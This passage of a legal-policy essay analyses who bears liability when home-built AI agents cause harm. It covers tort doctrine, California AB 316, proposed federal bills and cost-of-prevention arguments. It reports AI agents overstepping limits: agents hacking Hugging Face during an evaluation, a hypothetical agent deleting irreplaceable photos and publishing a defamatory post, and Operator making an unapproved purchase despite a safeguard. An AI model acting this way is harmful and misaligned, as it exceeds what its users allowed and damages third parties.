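When sound parts become dangerous in combination, the doctrine leaves responsibility with whoever combined them. A company that sells the combined product faces strict liability. This leaves a gap for home-built agents, because the assembler has sold nothing and the victim must prove carelessness.

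### Misuse and later modification

A maker can also argue that someone misused its product or changed it after sale. Misuse is a weak defence if the maker should have expected it. An upstream developer that advertises its model's ability to use tools would struggle to argue that connecting the model to a file system is misuse.

Two New York cases about machines show how courts treat the removal of a safeguard. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand by reaching through it. The manufacturer was not liable for a defective design, even though it knew the factory had made such holes. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. The same court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn users about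 the danger of removing a guard. Some other states allow design claims if the modification was foreseeable.

Under *Robinson*, an upstream developer would have a good defence if someone removed a model's refusals and this caused the harm. *Liriano* matters more when users weaken refusals by accident. Someone who deliberately removes refusals needs no warning that the model will refuse less, but a hobbyist who trains a model on everyday questions may not know that this can also make it refuse less. Upstream developers know of the research that shows this. A developer that did not mention the risk could be liable for failing to warn if a warning would have prevented the harm.

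Under current law, the main contributors are in roughly these positions:

| Contributor | Negligence | Strict product liability | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | Possible if careless training, testing or warnings caused the harm | Possible if the release was commercial and courts treat weights as a product | The model was a sound component, or someone changed it later |
| Fine-tuner | Possible if a reasonable person would have found the danger | Unlikely for a hobbyist who gives the model away | The victim cannot show that the fine-tuning caused the harm |
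| Skill author | Possible if the instructions or code were careless | Possible for a commercial skill | The assembler gave the agent too much access |
| Assembler | Possible if the set-up or supervision was careless | Unlikely, because the assembler supplied the system to nobody | The harm was not reasonably foreseeable |

### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, removes one possible defence for everyone in the table. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law makes no exception for hobbyists or open-weight models, and the word "modified" covers people who fine-tune or merge models.

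AB 316 prevents an assembler from arguing that an agent's decision relieves the assembler of responsibility. Without this law, a defendant might have compared the agent to an independent person. For example, if someone lends a neighbour a ladder and the neighbour uses it to burgle a house, a court may decide that the neighbour's choice relieves the lender of responsibility.

To hold anyone liable under the law, a victim must still prove the rest of the claim, and defendants may dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. A permitted argument can closely resemble a forbidden one. For example, the assembler could not argue that the agent decided on its own to delete the photos, but could argue that no reasonable person would have expected a photo organiser to delete the only copy.

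California's general rules, not AB 316, divide responsibility between the people who built and changed a system. In an ordinary injury case, each defendant at fault may have to pay all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only their own share of non-economic losses, such as pain. Suppose a home-built agent mismanages a heater and injures a guest, who has $10,000 in medical bills and $20,000 in damages for pain. A jury finds the assembler 60 per cent at fault and an untraceable fine-tuner 40 per cent. The assembler owes the full $10,000 plus $12,000 for pain, and the guest is unlikely to collect the other $8,000.

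### Why the federal hacking law fits agents badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, mostly covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission or intentionally damage one. It works well enough against a person who tells an agent to break into a system, because that person has the required intent. If the agent breaks in on its own while doing something else, its owner may not have intended the break-in, and a court cannot convict the agent or order it to pay because it is not a person.

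Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, thinks existing law may hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This fairly describes the gap in criminal law, but civil law may reach further. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, pointed to state negligence and product liability claims. Ohm expects "a lot of confusing case law" and would prefer a clearer statute (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

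In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit group, sued OpenAI that September under California's computer-access law. The group is seeking a court order against further unauthorised access rather than damages, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless. The law generally applies to people who act "knowingly", so the court may have to decide whose knowledge counts when an agent chooses the target.

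The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is of little use to the relative in the photo archive case, because the relative had given the assembler access to the archive and the assembler did not intend the deletion. The Act lets hacking victims sue for compensation in some cases, but it expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software.

### The federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed several changes to these rules, but none had become law by early December 2026. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

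| Proposal | Status | Who would be liable | Standard | People who modify models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 | Developers, and in some cases deployers | Negligence, a broken warranty, or strict liability for a dangerous defect | Liable as developers if the modification is "substantial" |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Introduced in the Senate in autumn 2026 | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Depends on what they knew and, for developers, on their safeguards | Unclear |
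| CLAIM Act | House draft, October 2026 | Developers | Liability even with reasonable care | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Developers of frontier models | Liability for unintended actions against third parties | Unclear |

The *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937, according to congress.wiki), a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, has the most detailed rules on modification. It would end the dispute over whether AI is a product by classifying AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

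Under the bill, a developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, even for personal use. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates such a system. The definitions contain no exception for hobbyists or open weights, so the fine-tuner and the assembler could both be developers. A skill author could be one too if the skill counted as an AI system.

A deployer who makes a "substantial modification" would be liable as a developer. The change must be deliberate, must alter the system's purpose, function, design or use, and must be one that the original developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated.

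Under this last condition, removing the refusals of an open-weight model released under the Apache 2.0 licence might not count as a substantial modification, however dangerous the result, because the licence authorises modification in general. A stricter licence might not change this, because upstream developers can anticipate that people will remove refusals. If the change is not substantial, the upstream developer would also lose the bill's protection from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. It could still argue that the model had no defect when released.

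The assembler, as deployer, may also be liable in the developer's place if the developer is bankrupt, outside the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. Someone who runs a model merged by anonymous hobbyists could then be liable for defects that the hobbyists introduced. The assembler could seek reimbursement from them, but that right is of little use if they can't be found.

Strict liability would be harder to apply to the assembler's own work, because the bill requires a defect "at the time of sale or distribution" and an assembler who keeps a system at home has neither sold nor distributed it.

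The bill covers more kinds of harm than the European directive, including financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. It would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. Read literally, that rule includes hobbyists abroad who upload a fine-tuned model, though few of them seem likely to comply.

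Hawley's other bill, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, deals only with hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the bill would create both criminal and civil liability. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, said it would amend the federal hacking law and set separate standards for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

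An assembler would presumably be an operator, but few could be shown to have known that their agent would hack anything. The standard for developers is more demanding, and the bill's effect on open-weight models would depend on whether a safeguard that users can remove is reasonable. 葉's report mentions no special rule for open weights. Neither harm in the photo archive case involved hacking, so the bill would not help the relative or the stranger.

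Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft CLAIM Act in October. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Stanciuc describes only the duties of developers, which leaves open whether a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model would count as a developer. Kahn (2026) noted in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could discourage open-source development.

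The SAFE AI Act is a bill mainly about the safety of frontier models, the most advanced ones. States could adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Their summary does not mention open weights or people who modify models. The bill would probably not cover the small models people run at home, but it might cover a modified copy of a large open-weight model.

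A model bill for state legislatures by the Future of Life Institute (2026) treats frontier developers as manufacturers unless a third party has substantially altered the model. The scope of this exception would depend largely on whether "substantially" refers to the amount of training or to its effect, since training on 100 harmless examples can remove most of a model's refusals.

### The two victims' claims under current law

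If everyone in the photo archive case lives in California, the relative's best claim is for negligence against the assembler, who left out easy precautions. AB 316 would stop the assembler from arguing in defense that the agent caused the harm on its own. The assembler could still argue that the compensation should be reduced because the relative was partly at fault for sharing the only copy.

The photos are hard to value. In *Mieske v. Bartell Drug Co.* (1979), a shop lost a family's home movies, and a jury awarded $7,500. The Washington Supreme Court upheld the award as the value of the films to their owners, although the law did not compensate for unusual sentimental value. The court also refused to enforce a notice limiting the shop's liability to the cost of new film. A California court need not follow that decision, and the assembler might argue that digital files are not property.

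The skill author is the next most promising defendant, but the relative would have to show that the skill probably caused the deletion. California courts can sometimes relax this requirement. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, who could not prove whose shot had hit his eye. The court held each hunter responsible unless he could prove that the shot was not his. The relative could not easily use this rule, because both hunters had been careless, while the photo archive may have been deleted because of a fine-tune or a lost instruction without anyone being careless.

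The stranger would sue the assembler for defamation. As a private individual, the stranger must prove that the accusation was false, that it reached other people and that the assembler was at least negligent. An assembler who lets an agent publish claims about real people without reading them first could well be negligent. The stranger's case would be stronger if the assembler learned of the post and left it up.

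OpenAI won an early defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in a Georgia court in 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. The court found that the journalist had not believed the claim, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered any damage, and that OpenAI had warned users about errors. The stranger's case is different because the agent published its accusation to people who may have seen no warning. But *Walters* suggests that suing the upstream developer would be difficult, especially after others had changed the model.

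The website that carried the post is an even less likely defendant. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects sites from liability for what their users publish. The assembler probably could not use that protection, because it covers only content from someone else, and the agent has no legal identity of its own.

If nobody knows who runs the agent, the stranger can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order the website or internet provider to identify the account holder. To protect anonymous speech, California courts first require evidence for the main parts of a defamation claim. The stranger generally has only a year from publication to sue, and the account may lead to a throwaway email address or a person abroad. An operator can come forward without giving a name, as the one behind the attack on Scott Shambaugh did.

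A judgment against someone without money may also be worthless. Home insurance may not help, because many policies cover only damage to physical property and offer defamation coverage as an optional extra. The relative could avoid most legal costs by using a small claims court, where individuals in California can claim up to $12,500. For a larger claim, each side normally pays its own lawyer, and lawyers who work for a share of the compensation have little reason to sue an assembler who cannot pay.

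## Arguments over how to divide responsibility

Under current law, people harmed by a home-built agent would mostly have to rely on a claim against the person who assembled it. Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether that is right. Some would make the upstream developer pay, and others the person who modifies or uses the model. Some argue that releasing a model openly should not excuse anyone from the ordinary rules. Still others would divide responsibility according to what each person knew and controlled.

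### How supply chains scatter responsibility

A reviewer for Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, observed that most proposals for regulating algorithms assume that somebody controls the system and can answer for it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) challenged this assumption in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. They describe AI systems as the joint work of a chain of organisations that pass data to one another, which makes it hard to assign responsibility to any one of them. Each organisation can see only part of the chain, a limit they call the accountability horizon. When a chain crosses borders, companies can also move work to countries with lighter rules.

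A hobbyist who merges models may know the makers of the parent models only by their account names, and usually knows nothing about the people who download the merged model.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often saw the questions in ethics guidelines as outside their power, ability or responsibility. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they partly blame modularity, the practice of building systems from standard parts so that nobody has to understand every part. An engineer who reuses a model may not know about bias in its training data, and the model's maker may not know how others will use it, so each can sincerely believe that the problem is someone else's.

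Interviews with 27 people cannot show how often this attitude leads to harm. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that there is still relatively little evidence on how organisations in these chains depend on one another.

### Making the upstream developer pay

The case for holding upstream developers responsible is that they know the most about how they trained and tested a model, and usually have the most money. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophes no matter how careful they had been. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or major disruption of critical infrastructure.

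The bill applies this liability to a "chain of development", meaning the frontier developers whose work on a model, or on any model it descends from, contributed to the abilities or set-up that caused the harm. The chain can include the developers that built the base model, did significant further training, or released the weights. It excludes anyone whose contribution was too remote for a reasonable jury to treat as a legal cause. A victim could claim the full amount from any developer in the chain, and the developers could then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed.

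Suppose one frontier company releases a model's weights, another trains the model further, a hobbyist removes its refusals, and a criminal uses it to shut down a power grid. Both companies could be liable under the bill, but the hobbyist would not. To count as a frontier developer, someone must have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times as many as it takes to train a typical 8-billion-parameter model. The bill also exempts independent people who build a model into an agent or just use it, though victims could still sue them under other laws.

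A company that releases a model's weights openly would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that a copy or derivative of the model caused within five years. The company would have difficulty arguing that it did not expect anyone to remove the model's refusals.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* covers smaller harms. To avoid being treated as the manufacturer, a developer would have to prove that someone else had substantially altered the model and so caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count as a substantial alteration, nor would any change the developer should have known the release would make possible. The developer would therefore remain responsible for most of what hobbyists do to its weights.

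The product liability bill could also affect hobbyists, despite its title. A model counts as "frontier" if it can handle two kinds of intellectual task and could cause death, serious injury or severe psychological harm without meaningful human control. Some models people run at home might qualify. A "deployer" includes someone who uses a model only for themselves. Deployers can be liable for the full damage if the model was defective and their own conduct helped cause the harm, so an assembler could have to pay for a developer's mistake and try to recover the money afterwards. However, the bill would cancel any contract term that made the assembler cover the developer's liability, such as the indemnity in Meta's Llama licence.

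Porcaro compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which can injure people even when everyone takes care. Under strict liability, a jury would not have to study cutting-edge research to decide what care was reasonable. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might each be liable for the full damage. That would not help much with a home-built agent, whose assembler is both host and user. He acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied strict liability to physical harm, so it might not cover a false accusation.

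The main objection is that strict liability would discourage open release. A developer that gives away a model receives only a small part of the benefit to researchers, small companies and hobbyists, but would pay for all the harm. The objection is weaker against the catastrophe bill, which would not apply to most models that people run at home. It is stronger against the product liability bill, which would have courts consider how well a model's safeguards resist fine-tuning when deciding whether the model was defective. No open-weight model has yet withstood a determined attempt to remove its refusals, so this factor could count against all of them.

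### Negligence or strict liability

The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan mostly opposes strict liability for developers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he gives the example of a developer that lets a university fine-tune its model to diagnose rare diseases. If the university fine-tunes it carelessly and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis, he thinks the university should pay, not the developer, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer can neither foresee nor easily insure against everything others might do with it.

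He also argues that strict liability can weaken incentives for safety when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but the disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Under strict liability, the company would lose everything either way, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence law, choosing the safer release might help persuade a jury that the company had been careful.

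Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, thinks negligence law fails when no known precaution could have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model that could cause such harm can itself be negligent. Weil would use subsidies to reward the wider benefits of AI, but Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could direct the subsidies precisely enough to stop developers from disabling useful abilities out of fear of lawsuits.

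His defence of negligence law depends on two changes to it. Courts would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide. Developers would owe a duty to avoid some financial and emotional harm that current negligence law does not cover. He is open to a narrow form of strict product liability for the worst malfunctions, but he thinks liability alone is not enough and that governments need to require safety work before harm occurs.

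These changes would help a victim of a company's chatbot more than the relative in the photo archive case. Deleting the only copy of a photo looks like a malfunction, but it does not show which contributor was careless. Extending product liability to free releases could also be unfair to hobbyists. Ramakrishnan points out that a hobbyist who put a defective free model into an app could then be strictly liable for the model developer's mistake.

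### Making the person who modifies or uses the model pay

Some defenders of open release would place responsibility on whoever puts a model to use. In a 2024 post that Ramakrishnan cites, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that liability should attach to specific applications and not to base models. Eric Hartford's comparison of a model to a knife or a car leads to a similar conclusion. Courts have accepted this reasoning for some ordinary goods. US courts, for instance, have held that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers have valid driving licences.

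The best argument for this position is that the user makes the choices that turn a general-purpose model into a specific danger. In the photo archive case, the upstream developer did not know the archive existed, while the assembler could have made it read-only and knew that a relative also used it.

Even so, Ramakrishnan calls complete immunity for developers indefensible, and there are good reasons to agree when it comes to open weights. A hobbyist may not realise that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. If the developer is never liable for this danger, it has little financial reason to test for it or warn people.

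Many of the people who would have to pay under this position also have little money, and some, such as the pseudonymous makers of uncensored models, may be impossible to find. The assembler is easier to find, at least when the victim is a relative, but may have far too little to cover the damage.

### No general exemption for open release

In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025), David Atkinson argues that open-source generative AI should meet the same legal and ethical standards as proprietary AI. Atkinson teaches at the University of Texas at Austin and was formerly a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases open models. He accepts that openness lets other researchers check results and study how models work. But he finds little evidence that open models benefit society more than proprietary ones, and he does not think openness excuses breaches of copyright, privacy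 or contract.

He also criticises the argument that more open research will eventually fix the problems that open models cause, because people who never agreed to take part in that research would be harmed in the meantime. As an exception, he proposes a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions.

A university team studying how refusals work might qualify for the safe harbour. A hobbyist who uploads a merged model for storytelling probably would not, because the work is non-commercial but isn't research. The safe harbour is less generous than the European rules, several of which protect people who share open-source work non-commercially.

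Atkinson's view seems right for large companies that release weights to strengthen their business. Open release already gives them an advantage in court. A hosted service can keep logs, but when someone misuses downloaded weights, the victim may be unable to prove which model was involved. Ramakrishnan worries that this gives developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. A legal exemption would add to that advantage.

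The argument is less convincing for hobbyists, since even simple paperwork could lead someone with no income from a model to stop sharing it. But under negligence law, the same standard could require extensive tests from a frontier company and only a clear label on an uncensored model from a hobbyist. Atkinson's argument is also mainly about legal compliance and the claimed benefits of openness, so it does not settle who should pay when several careful people contribute to an accident.

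### Dividing responsibility by knowledge and control

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) proposes allocating responsibility according to each participant's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use the models, while users know what they want from the system but may not have heard of those weaknesses. The people in between, who adapt the model, often have less technical skill than the developer. Some risks appear only when the parts work together, so perhaps nobody knew about them beforehand.

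In the photo archive case, this approach would require the skill author to disclose that the skill deletes files, the framework's maintainers to consider safer default settings, and the assembler to limit the agent's access. None of them would have to vouch for the whole system. This fits the way people build such systems better than the other positions do, because each person can carry out their own duty.

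Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, propose that a regulated organisation using AI, such as a bank, should remain the main responsible party, with its suppliers sharing some of the responsibility. A bank can demand information from its suppliers by contract, but an assembler who downloads a free merged model has no such leverage.

Tying responsibility to knowledge could also encourage people to avoid learning about harm. Ramakrishnan warns that developers may avoid testing because the results could help someone sue them. The rule would therefore also have to cover what people should have known. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers who fail to look for harm or to disclose it.

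Contributors who can't be found pose the hardest problem, because either the victim goes without their share of the compensation or the other contributors must cover it. Lawmakers could make a model hub pay the missing share unless it identified the uploader, much as European product law sometimes treats distributors. Hubs would then probably demand proof of identity from every uploader, including hobbyists whose models harm nobody.

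### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists ask who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The aim is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions. If whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply has to pay for it, they have a financial reason to take precautions.

Suppose that a million people use an open-weight model in home-built agents. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance every year of causing $500,000 of harm. That means ten accidents a year on average, with expected losses of

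1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × $500,000 = $5 million

The developer could add a safeguard for $1 million a year that prevents 40 per cent of the harm where it remains in place. But 30 per cent of users, who are no more or less risky than the rest, remove it. The safeguard therefore saves

0.7 × 0.4 × $5 million = $1.4 million

Alternatively, every user could isolate the agent from important files and accounts. This costs each user $3 a year, or $3 million in total, and prevents 80 per cent of the harm, which saves $4 million. The table compares the results, assuming that the two measures work independently when people use both.

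| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Losses that remain | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5.00 million | $5.00 million |
| Developer's safeguard | $1 million | $3.60 million | $4.60 million |
| Isolation by every user | $3 million | $1.00 million | $4.00 million |
| Both | $4 million | $0.72 million | $4.72 million |

The developer's safeguard saves more per dollar, but isolation has the lowest total cost. Using both is wasteful, because once everyone has isolated their agents, the safeguard would cost $1 million and prevent only another $280,000 of harm. On these figures, the test supports making users responsible.

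That result depends on users isolating their agents. Each user who does so produces a net saving of $1, so at least 400,000 would have to do it to match the safeguard's net saving of $400,000. The safeguard could also save less than the table shows. If the people who removed it caused half of all the harm, it would save only $1 million, which is what it costs.

The cheapest option might be for the framework's maintainers to switch isolation on by default. If this reduced the cost of isolation to $1 per user, the total would fall to $2 million plus the cost of the maintainers' own work. But a default that gets in people's way may not last, and some of the maintainers are volunteers, who may not be able to afford the work even if they can prevent harm most cheaply.

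### When the user cannot pay

If each user owns only $50,000, an accident still costs the victim $500,000, but the user can pay at most a tenth of that. Without isolation, the user's expected annual payment falls from $5 to 50 cents. Under strict liability, isolating the agent would reduce it to 10 cents, so a user who thought only about money would not spend $3 to save 40 cents. The user would have to own at least $375,000 for isolation to pay for itself.

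Negligence law would barely improve this. If isolation counted as reasonable care, a user who isolated the agent would owe nothing and save the full 50 cents. Ramakrishnan's argument about incentives near bankruptcy applies to a huge company choosing between disasters, but hardly applies to a person with modest savings and a very small risk. The ten victims each year would also lose at least $450,000 each, or at least $4.5 million in total.

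If the developer were solvent, making it pay would solve much of the compensation problem and give it a reason to add the safeguard. But it would still face $3.6 million in expected claims every year for a model it gives away, so it might prefer to offer the model only through its own servers.

Insurance could help by replacing a small chance of an enormous bill with a regular payment. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair annual premium would be $5 for an ordinary agent and $1 for an isolated one. The $4 discount would make isolation worthwhile even for someone with few assets. But a person who can lose at most $50,000 has little financial reason to pay $5 to cover harm to strangers, so lawmakers would probably have to make the insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers.

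Such a rule would be hard to enforce because home-built agents, unlike cars, are not registered. The insurer would also have to check that the agent stayed isolated. Isolation produces a net benefit of only $1 per user, so any check that cost more would cancel it. Insurance might therefore pay victims without doing much to prevent accidents.

Accidents may also come in clusters. An insurer could manage ten separate accidents a year, but if a faulty update to a popular skill caused 1,000 at once, the bill would be $500 million, or a hundred years of premiums at $5 per user.

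Another option is a no-fault fund that pays victims without establishing who was responsible. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats such funds as an alternative to lawsuits or to legal immunity granted in return for audits and disclosure. One of its examples is OpenAI's Operator agent, which spent $31.43 on eggs without its user's permission even though OpenAI had built in a safeguard against unapproved purchases. A fund could compensate people for such failures without a dispute over whether anyone had been careless.

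Such a fund would help victims when a judgment can't be paid or an author can't be traced, because they would not have to find someone who could pay. Someone would still have to finance it, and contributors would have less reason to be careful unless the fund could recover money from those at fault. Ramakrishnan sees a possible case for government compensation if AI causes widespread unemployment and inequality, but sees no obvious reason to limit it to injuries caused by AI. Someone who loses family photos to a burst pipe, for example, has suffered the same loss as the relative.
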